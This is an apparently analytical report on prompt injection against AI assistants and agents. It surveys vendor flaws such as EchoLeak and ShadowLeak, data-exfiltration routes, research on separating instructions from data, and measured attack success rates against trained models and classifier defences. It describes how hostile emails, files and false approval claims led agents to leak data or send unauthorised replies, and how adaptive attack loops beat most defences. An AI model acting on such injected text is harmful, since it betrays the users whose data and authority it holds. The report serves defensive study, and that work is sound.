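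Most of those who found these flaws also sell protection against them. AppOmni (2025) announced a product to defend ServiceNow's agents on 19 November, as news of its research was appearing. Aim, Radware and PromptArmor all promote their own defences in their accounts of their attacks. This gives them a reason to describe the danger in strong terms, but it isn't a good reason to doubt that the flaws existed. Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce changed their products in response, and Bugcrowd, which receives flaw reports for OpenAI, reproduced the ZombieAgent attack itself.

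The researchers supplied the hostile text in every case, and usually the victim's data too. Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak is somewhat credible, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's own systems. The lack of known victims is less reassuring for ShadowLeak, because the data would have left directly from OpenAI's servers. A victim company's own network logs would have had no record of this, so the company might never have known it had anything to report.

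### What the vendors repaired

| Product and flaw | Where hostile text entered | Data within reach | How it could leave | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | An email from outside | The conversation, and whatever Copilot fetched for the employee | An image in Copilot's answer | Removed more links and images; reportedly let customers limit the use of outside mail |
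| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak) | An email | The connected mailbox | A web request from OpenAI's servers | Stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses |
| ChatGPT (ZombieAgent) | An email or a shared file | Connected mail and files, past chats, memory | Web requests that complied with the new rule | Fixed the flaw in December 2025 |
| Notion 3.0 | A PDF | The client list in the demonstration | The web search tool | Issued a security update |
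| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | A public web form | Customer records | A request for an image | Limited agents to approved web addresses |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Content that one agent read | Records open to more powerful agents | Actions by the recruited agents | Updated the documentation |
| Copilot Cowork (messages to the user) | A downloaded skill file | Nearly any file the user could open | An image in a message to the user | PromptArmor reported no fix |

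Most of the fixes whose details are public blocked the routes by which data could leave. Salesforce said in an alert, quoted by The Hacker News, that its list of approved addresses protects data "after a successful prompt injection". OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard checks whether the agent is about to pass information from the conversation to a third party. OpenAI says it is for cases in which an attack has already manipulated the agent.

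OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the check works. OpenAI keeps an index of addresses that its software has found on the public web, without access to any user's conversations. The agent can automatically open any address in the index, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee that a page will be free of harmful instructions.

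There are good reasons to focus on controlling where an agent can send data. Attackers can phrase a hostile instruction in endless ways, and Ravia points out that classifiers lack enough realistic examples to learn from. But ordinary code can check an address against a list, however thoroughly an attacker has fooled the model. Even Willison, who has criticised vendors on this subject for years, wrote when OpenAI released Lockdown Mode in June that it "looks really good to me" (Willison, 2026), although it only guards against data being sent out.

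This approach is weak because data could leave these products through images, a web search, a browsing tool and a message to the user, and fixing one of these routes did nothing about the others. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* also raises the concern that some OpenAI developers may not know about the company's link check, and so may build features without it. Willison (2026), writing about Copilot Cowork, still considered preventing these leaks the biggest challenge in designing agents.

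Vendors have also been slow to fix these flaws. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and almost twelve to fix ZombieAgent. Customers did not know about the flaws during that time and could do little to protect themselves. But because these products run on the vendor's servers, one fix protects every customer at once. With older kinds of software, many companies remain exposed for months because they haven't installed the update.

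Some changes did more than block the routes by which data could leave. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft began removing certain links and images from outside content before Copilot read it, and reportedly let customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. The second measure limits what an attacker can get the model to read, but also leaves useful mail out of its answers. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* (2025) show that in August 2025 the company began requiring a person's confirmation before its standard agents could cancel an order, reset a password or take several other actions. This helps against attacks that change records, which a list of approved addresses would not stop.

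It is unclear whether the repairs made the models any harder to deceive. OpenAI says it also trains its models to resist prompt injection, and vendors don't publish everything they change. The researchers who found the flaws also didn't run the same set of attacks before and after a repair, which a fair comparison would need. Radware came closest when it tested ChatGPT again. Less than two months after OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak, the same team could still make ChatGPT follow instructions in a stranger's email, and the new rule about web addresses only meant they had to find a different way to get the data out.

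## Is the weakness built into language models?

Vendors have mostly repaired their assistants by blocking the ways private data could get out, and critics think vendors had no better option. The critics argue that nobody can prevent attackers from deceiving a language model, because it has no boundary between the instructions it should follow and the text it should only read. Programmers learned to fix a similar weakness in databases, but the critics say the same fix doesn't work for language models.

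### The cure for SQL injection

Databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the furniture maker runs a web page where a supplier can type its name and see its past quotations. A careless programmer might paste the typed name straight into a command:

`SELECT price FROM quotations WHERE supplier = '[typed name]'`

When someone types "Aldgrove Timber", the database returns Aldgrove's prices. But only the quotation marks in the command show where the name begins and ends, so if a visitor types a quotation mark, the database may read the text after it as part of the command. This attack, called SQL injection, could let the visitor see or erase other suppliers' records.

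A parameterised query prevents it by sending the command and the name separately:

`SELECT price FROM quotations WHERE supplier = ?`

The database fixes the meaning of the command first, and uses the name only as something to look up. If a visitor types SQL into the box, the database searches for a supplier with that name and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to recognise an attack or foresee its wording.

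David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection has no equivalent cure, because an LLM receives instructions and data alike as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A developer can write "treat the following email as information only", but that sentence and the email both just affect what the model predicts next. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. He calls an LLM "inherently confusable", unlike Tymshare's compiler, a confused deputy that its owners could have repaired.

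Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, describe the same gap, saying that today's LLMs have no mechanism for marking a token's privileges. They also argue that each obvious remedy creates a new vulnerability. Attackers can copy the marks developers put around outside text, claim a higher rank if developers rank instructions by source, and deceive a second model that checks the first. An agent is useful because it follows instructions in plain language, so a filter strict enough to stop every hostile instruction would stop legitimate ones too.

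### Labels that models overlook

The objection about marks is weaker than it looks. Chat software already wraps each block of text in a tag that shows whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out that the provider, not the attacker, controls these tags, but they found that the tags have too little effect on the model.

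To measure this, they took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in several different tags. They trained a simple classifier to tell, from the numbers inside the model, which tag surrounded a passage. The passages were identical apart from the tags, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, it correctly picked out the model's own reasoning, with an average score of 85%. The score was still 83% when they removed the tags and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so the model was identifying the source of the text mainly by its style.

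Attacks succeeded more often when the same confusion was greater. In 1,000 attempts to make agents give away data, the attacks worked 2% of the time when the classifier detected the least confusion about the source, and 70% of the time when it detected the most.

These results explain how a stranger's text can acquire the user's authority even when the software has labelled it correctly. But they describe current models, and a model built or trained differently might do better. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but they also say that scientists don't know how much of it is inherent in LLMs and how much comes from training.

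### Attempts to build the boundary into the model

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text: the system's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally whatever tools return. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a procedure. Start with every possible response, and go down the ranks. At each rank, keep only the responses that satisfy its instructions, unless that would leave none, in which case ignore those instructions. In symbols, if *B* is the set of responses still allowed and *C* the set that satisfies the instructions at rank *i*:

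*Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ* if that set is not empty; otherwise *Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁*

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. During training, a second model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranked rule, and revised them after seeing the results. Across 16 tests, the share of responses that followed the higher-ranked rule rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

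That is a large improvement, but the people still succeeded about one time in eight, whereas a parameterised query works every time. The definition also leaves a gap, because the model discards a low-ranked instruction only if it conflicts with a higher one. If Dana asks for a summary of her mail and says nothing about sending replies, it isn't obvious that an email asking for a reply conflicts with anything.

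Other researchers have tried to copy the database fix more closely. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes two methods. StruQ, short for "structured queries", gives instructions and data separate channels, and its reported attack success rates were below 2%. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better, and reportedly reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 2%. Maloyan and Namiot collected these results from other papers and didn't repeat the tests.

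*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself. A model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, and a word normally gets the same list wherever it comes from. ASIDE takes the numbers for data tokens in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "send" would then enter the model as different numbers in Dana's request than in Aldgrove's email. Aldgrove couldn't imitate Dana's version, because the software chooses the version based on where the text came from. Raghavan and Schneier found that today's products lack such a way to mark tokens.

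A mark that separates instructions from data helps only if it changes what the model does. Zverev and colleagues tested this with a measure from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data* (2024), in which an unrelated instruction is placed either among the real instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction when it is among the real instructions and ignores it when it is in the data. ASIDE raised the scores of small open models by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points without any training on attacks. The share of successful attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

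ASIDE also requires the software to know in advance which text is data. This is easy for an email program, but harder for a general assistant whose user pastes in mixed notes and requests. The model also has to learn from examples what the rotation means, so it can get this wrong. Parameterised queries don't have this problem, because the database engine is ordinary code that can only look the value up. So David C is right that researchers are adding the distinction to a technology that didn't have it, but it's not yet known how well a model could eventually learn it.

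### An email with no hidden command

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that attackers could deceive even a model that never mistook data for instructions. Sahar Abdelnabi helped write the 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection and the 2024 paper that measured how well models separate instructions from data. She now thinks this separation is the wrong goal for capable agents.

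Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The email contains nothing hidden, and handling such requests is the agent's job. The right response depends on whether the department head really approved the refund. An agent that ignores every statement in its incoming mail will be safe from false approvals, but it will also ignore real ones.

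To analyse such cases they use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this theory, no information is simply public or secret. A patient properly tells a doctor about an illness, and the doctor does wrong by telling the patient's employer. Five parameters describe a flow of information, and the customs of the setting determine which combinations are acceptable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five to an agent's actions. If Aldgrove emails Dana's assistant to ask for next year's oak forecast, and adds that Dana's manager has agreed to share it, the parameters are:

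- the sender, who originated the request (Aldgrove);
- the receiver, who gets the result (also Aldgrove);
- the subject, whose data or interests are at stake (the furniture maker);
- the information type, meaning the data or action requested (sending the forecast);
- the transmission principle, meaning the authority that permits it (the manager's agreement).

The first four are the same whether or not the manager agreed. The assistant's decision depends on the last, and its only evidence for that is a sentence Aldgrove wrote.

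The impossibility argument compares two situations that look identical to the assistant. In both, Aldgrove says the manager agreed, but in one Aldgrove made this up. The assistant can't tell which situation it is in, so it must send the forecast with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore wrongly sends the forecast with probability *p* when the claim is false, and wrongly withholds it with probability 1 − *p* when the claim is true. These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

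The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only where two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem doesn't prove that they exist in every use of an agent. If managers record their approvals in a system that Aldgrove can't write to, and the assistant checks that system, the two situations no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, without a formal proof, that attackers can invent endless kinds of claim, while each method of checking covers only some of them.

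That is true, but a company only needs to check the claims that would lead to a harmful action, and it decides which actions the agent can take. The argument is therefore strongest against an agent with broad powers that must work without asking anyone, which is the case the two researchers have in mind.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, are more hopeful. They think security and usefulness conflict because text is judged apart from its circumstances. An instruction to delete a certain file, for example, may be routine tidying or sabotage. They propose that the agent's defences check whether it is pursuing a task the user authorised, whether each action serves that task, whether the instructions came from an authenticated source, and whether data stays where it is allowed to be. A system with all of this information could block the deletion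 only when it is sabotage.

But someone would have to supply the information a defence needs, including which piece of text caused the model to act. Siu and colleagues represent this knowledge with an idealised function that may have no perfect version in practice. This is compatible with the impossibility argument, which concerns an agent that lacks such knowledge.

### How agents handled false approvals

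Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails to test the argument. The emails in each pair differed by one clause. In one email, the clause falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply, such as from an earlier agreement or a company policy. In the other, the clause made no such claim and might say only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither email contained the typical phrases of a prompt injection.

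The researchers first gave all 8,400 emails to two detectors made by Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless email. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The two detectors had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, slightly worse and slightly better than guessing.

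Meta built these detectors to find a different kind of text, so the result mostly shows a gap in what they cover. Someone could probably train a detector to notice claims of approval, but it would also flag the true ones, because an email alone doesn't show whether the approval is real.

Next, the researchers gave the emails to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and to a version of it trained with SecAlign. Both models could send replies. Some users asked only for a summary, so the model should not have replied. Others asked for a reply. The table shows how often each model sent one.

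| Model | Summary requested, neutral email | Summary requested, false authority | Reply requested, neutral email | Reply requested, false authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| The same model with SecAlign training | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The model trained to resist injection sent unauthorised replies much more often than the ordinary model, 88.2% of the time against 54.0%. But it also did so when the email made no false claim of authority. Adding the false claim raised the rate by only about four percentage points for the ordinary model and three for the trained one. Most of the unwanted replies came from a general readiness to answer mail, which the training seems to have increased. The result is a good reason to test safety-trained models on ordinary work, but it isn't much evidence that false claims of authority deceive models.

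The trained model was also worse at warning about injections. On 4,300 older injections written by people, neither model sent anything. But when the researchers asked for a warning about suspicious content, the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of the injections and the trained one only 54.6%. A model that has learned to disregard hostile text may also fail to report it. These comparisons cover one model and one kind of training, so other methods may not have the same effect.

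### The 96.7% result

The evidence about deception comes from a separate experiment, in which one copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to mislead another. The user had again asked only for a task such as a summary. After each failure, a judge model explained what had gone wrong, and the attacker tried again, up to 15 times in each of three runs. The attacks succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original, unrefined emails.

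Most of the emails that worked made the approval look like the user's own words. The agent could not check this and repeated the claim as something the user had said. The same emails also worked on other companies' models, in 63.3% of cases for GPT-5.4, 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The gap between 0.67% and 96.7% is the paper's most useful finding, because a company that tested its agent only with the original emails would have thought it nearly immune. But a success meant that the agent sent a reply. In a typical example, the reply confirmed that a team had attended a training course, which is much less serious than sending out a price list. The agent's instructions told it to send a reply whenever it judged one appropriate, without drafting it first or asking the user, so the test left out the most common safeguard in office products.

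The attacker could also read the agent's instructions and learn why each attempt had failed, which an outsider who emails a company usually can't do. Attackers can, however, practise on their own accounts, as Radware did with ChatGPT. The figure shows what a well-informed attacker can do to an unsupervised agent, and shouldn't be read as the chance that the next hostile email will succeed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tried emails that relied on argument alone, such as the claim that a delay would hurt the user. These rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They worked 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, but the researchers don't treat that number as firm because the attacking model sometimes broke the rules by inventing an approval.

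Stating permissions more clearly helped some models a great deal. In 100 further scenarios with no attacker, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases, but in none when the user had said that outside messages needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. Some of the ambiguity in the impossibility argument therefore comes from users' vague instructions, and a company can reduce it by writing clearer ones. But an instruction in the context window is still only text, and GPT-5.2 sometimes failed to follow it.

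### People are deceived too

Nothing in the impossibility proof is specific to language models. If Dana read Aldgrove's email herself and couldn't reach her manager, she would face the same choice with the same risk of error. Companies function even though their employees are sometimes deceived, and vendors say companies can also function with agents that are sometimes deceived.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its computer system caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI reasons that detecting a well-made injection is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and that the system should limit the damage when detection fails. Fortune (2025) quoted an earlier post in which OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like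 online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading.

Schneier and Raghavan give some reasons to doubt it. A restaurant worker has instincts about strangers, experience of whom to trust, and workplace procedures to follow. If a request feels wrong, the worker stops and asks the boss, whereas an LLM, they say, "will just make the call". They also think LLMs fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a third-grader.

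This is too harsh on newer models. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's published examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified an email's claim of approval as unsupported and left the decision to the user. It complied only after the attacker had rewritten the email several times. People can also be much easier to fool than Schneier and Raghavan's restaurant worker. The two writers themselves recall a scammer who phoned fast-food restaurants, pretended to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees.

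A stronger objection is that copies of a model resemble one another far more than employees do. Ten buyers have different habits, and one who becomes suspicious can warn the rest. An email that deceives one copy of a model has a good chance of deceiving the others, and the emails written for Claude often worked on its competitors too. A limit that is adequate for a person may therefore be too loose for an agent. A shop that caps refunds at $50 loses little when one worker is fooled, but if an agent handles every complaint, the shop could lose that amount thousands of times a day.

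OpenAI's comparison is still useful because it changes what a company has to achieve. Employers hire clerks without proof that they can never be fooled. They limit what a clerk may do alone and require a second signature for the rest.

### What a company can do with a model that attackers can deceive

The argument that the weakness is built in is strong when applied to the model alone. No current LLM can guarantee that it will treat text as data rather than instructions, as a parameterised query does for a database. Methods for building in such a guarantee have so far reduced failures but not eliminated them. Even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly, an agent would still have to guess whether claims it can't check are true. A company should therefore assume that some hostile text will get through, whichever model it buys and however well it was trained.

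None of this shows that private data must leak. The next-token argument applies only to the model, not to the mail server or other ordinary software around it. The impossibility argument allows for outside checks, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend a layer of software that verifies claims against reliable records. But they warn that if the surrounding software cuts the agent off from everything strangers write, the agent can't act on a real approval either. The question is therefore how much useful work the agent can still do with the protection in place.

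David C concludes from the same technical argument that companies should rely mainly on safeguards that don't involve an LLM, and be wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He also suggests that they log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may show up in the logs.

He fears that companies will learn this slowly. SQL injection attacks began in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and by then many websites depended on databases that few of their owners had protected. It took a decade of breaches to make the safer methods normal, even though that problem had a cure. He says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection, it may not be a good use for an LLM. The furniture maker can probably tolerate an assistant that occasionally confirms the wrong meeting, but it would be unwise to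 let the same assistant change suppliers' bank details by itself, even if only one attack in a thousand succeeded.

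## Can training, filters or approval prompts stop the attacks?

Anthropic reports a success rate of roughly one in a thousand for single attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7. The main ways vendors can get the rate that low are training the model to resist hostile text, screening text and actions with a classifier, and asking a person to approve actions before the agent takes them. All three are probabilistic defences, which make a bad action less likely but don't rule it out. A company that wants to rely on them needs to know how the vendor measured the rate, because a defence can stop nearly every attack in one test and almost none in another.

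### How the three defences work

Developers train a model to resist injection by giving it tasks with hostile text planted in the material. The model earns a reward if it ignores the planted text and still finishes the user's task. If it didn't have to finish the task, it could learn to stop work whenever anything looked suspicious, and an attacker could then disrupt the task just by planting suspicious text.

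The planted attacks can be written by people or by another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. OpenAI, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), says GPT-Red trains alongside a varied group of defending models, so it has to find new attacks as they improve. In OpenAI's tests against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

A classifier can check what goes into the model or what comes out. Dana's company could screen Aldgrove's email before her assistant reads it, or it could check each action the assistant proposes, such as sending Aldgrove a folder. One advantage of checking actions is that sending the folder looks much the same however Aldgrove words its email.

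Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has an "auto mode" with two checks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), one check scans incoming material and warns the model about likely injections. The other blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

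An approval prompt leaves the decision to a person. Before the assistant sends the folder, it shows Dana the recipient and the attachment and waits for her approval. She may have information that no classifier has, such as whether her manager agreed to share the oak forecast, but the prompt protects her only if she reads it.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. These attacks worked against some earlier model, and the developers may have built the defence with them in mind. But a real attacker whose email fails can write a different one. An adaptive attack is one that someone revises in response to the particular defence it faces.

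Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. In 14 of the 37 attack papers, researchers searched automatically for attack text that worked, but people building defences still tested them mainly against handwritten templates. Wang and colleagues warn that this creates a "false sense of security".

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how misleading a defence's apparent security can be. It tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of those defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Florian Tramèr, who in 2023 had predicted a security disaster.

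All their attacks ran in a loop that generated hostile text, scored the results and used the most promising attempts to write the next ones. In the version they used most against agents, one language model wrote the candidates and another scored them from 1 to 10. The first model then received a selection of past attempts, with their scores and the agent's responses, and wrote new candidates meant to improve on them. The attack could use up to 800 queries per scenario. In another version, the researchers also retrained the attacking model on its own scores.

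The table shows the eight defences tested against the search attack on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection, and the other rows use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks finished |
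|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 72% |
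| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. The fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time against ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and much less often against the trained version, so the training seemed to have removed most of the danger. But the adaptive attack succeeded every time against the ordinary model and 96% of the time against the trained one. The fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which had no added defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios, usually within about 60 queries.

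The other four defences did no better. StruQ, the separate-channels method with reported attack success rates below 2%, failed in every case the team tried. Data Sentinel gives a detector a secret word to repeat, on the theory that hostile text will distract it. The attackers got past this defence every time too. The last two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from talking a model into giving harmful answers, a different problem from injection. Attacks succeeded against them 96% to 100% of the time.

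The classifiers also interfered with ordinary work. PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished from 74% to 39%. Wang and colleagues separately tested eight defences and found none that was at once trustworthy, useful and fast. Some tripled the computing needed.

The attackers in these tests saw much more than someone emailing Dana usually would, so the results don't mean that an outsider could get into any company's assistant nine times out of ten. The attackers could query the defended system hundreds of times, and against the classifiers they also saw the detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all, not how much computing that would take. Giving attackers these advantages is normal in security research, which assumes that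 attackers will learn how a system works.

The team also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual submissions failed. On one task, only about 0.2% of submissions got past GPT-5 Mini, with or without Prompt Sandwiching, but even that low rate meant that at least one attacker succeeded.

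### Training on better attacks

Nasr and colleagues think training fails when developers use a fixed set of attacks, but they don't dismiss it altogether. They point to earlier work on image recognition, where models became meaningfully more robust only when developers kept generating new attacks during training. GPT-Red generates new attacks in this way to train OpenAI's models.

The results are an improvement, but a much bigger one for some attacks than for others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that GPT-Red wrote. In tests of indirect attacks, which arrive in content the agent reads, the average failure rate was 3.77%, about 75 times higher. The second figure is more relevant to a company worried about emails from strangers.

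Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more secure. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two attack tools against the same small model, then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's findings. The first tool found 7,132 working attacks and the second 4,282. When tested with new attacks on 40 difficult tasks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on as many as 19, and the other on at most 11. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

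The researchers think the first tool had mostly reworded a few tricks. They built a system that rewards an attacking model for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to four of the 40 difficult tasks (10%).

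That is far better than the 2025 defences achieved, and the agent finished slightly more ordinary tasks than before. PromptGuard blocked a little more under one of the attacks, but it discards the whole email, not just the injection, and the agent using it completed the user's task only 16% of the time. In an office, a supplier could stop the assistant from working by sending it suspicious mail.

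### The lowest rates so far

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time in a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The rate rises to around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, which should matter more to a buyer.

Anthropic then commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test newer models in the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and tried each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm in real life, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time when Codex reviewed its actions automatically, and 19.03% of the time in Codex's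 Full Access mode.

In this comparison, almost all of Anthropic's resistance to the attacks came from its models rather than from auto mode. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had very few left to stop. The Codex results are better evidence of what an automatic reviewer can add, since OpenAI's reviewer cut the number of successful attacks by about two-thirds.

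Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on Opus 4.7, which was not in the test. The attacks were therefore fixed rather than adapted to the models being tested, though they were harder to resist than a list of old templates. Both tools used a browser connection written by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

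Auto mode's classifier did less well when tested by itself. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were built to find weak points and that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

If a model gives way to 0.1% of attacks and a classifier misses 7%, about one attack in 14,000 would get past both, provided that the two fail independently. That assumption is doubtful because an attacker will look for text that defeats both. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks continued to work when they combined several detectors.

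Newer results come from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which attacks models during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, by using flaws like those found in real products. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding 2.4% of the time. The success rate was 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5, and 91.4% against xAI's Grok 4.5. Across the 21 models in the original test, the rate was 34.9%. The margins of error for Astra and the two Claude models are about four percentage points, so their order could easily change.

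So Opus 5 has a rate of zero in one test and 10% in another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.77% in OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, 5.83% and 19.03% in tests Anthropic paid for, and 33.3% in PromptArmor's. The tests used different tasks, settings and attacks, so these numbers could all be correct. But the differences also fit the companies' incentives. PromptArmor sells protection and advertises how often its attacks beat leading models, while the model companies prefer to publish low rates. A company choosing an assistant should treat a rate as the result of one test, and ideally have someone attack the assistant as the company plans to configure it.

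In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. After about 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. Irarrázaval had instructed the assistant never to reveal credentials, run code or change its own files because of an email. A purchasing assistant that has to act on suppliers' requests can't follow rules quite so strict, but the result suggests that a current model can resist many determined amateurs.

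### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At the 3.77% that OpenAI measured for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacker would have an even chance after 18 attempts and a 98% chance after 100. The Decoder likewise writes that a sizable number of attacks will get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

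Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7 show that real attempts aren't independent. At a 0.1% success rate per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 9.5% of the time. Anthropic reports only 5–6%, even though the attacker could adapt. Attacks probably succeed repeatedly in a few scenarios and fail in most, however many times someone tries. The 63% is therefore a poor forecast for any single company, because its assistant may withstand a thousand emails or fail by the tenth.

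Independence between attempts matters less to an attacker who sends one hostile email to each of 1,000 companies, which costs almost nothing. If the average success rate is 0.1%, the expected number of successes is one, whether or not the attempts are related.

A test with zero successful attacks needs similar care. A plausible upper limit on the true success rate is the value of *p* at which zero successes would still happen 5% of the time. For 720 independent attempts, solving (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰ = 0.05 gives about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If a model that resists a scenario once nearly always resists it again, the repeats add almost no information, so the calculation has to use 72 instead of 720, and the upper limit rises to about 4%.

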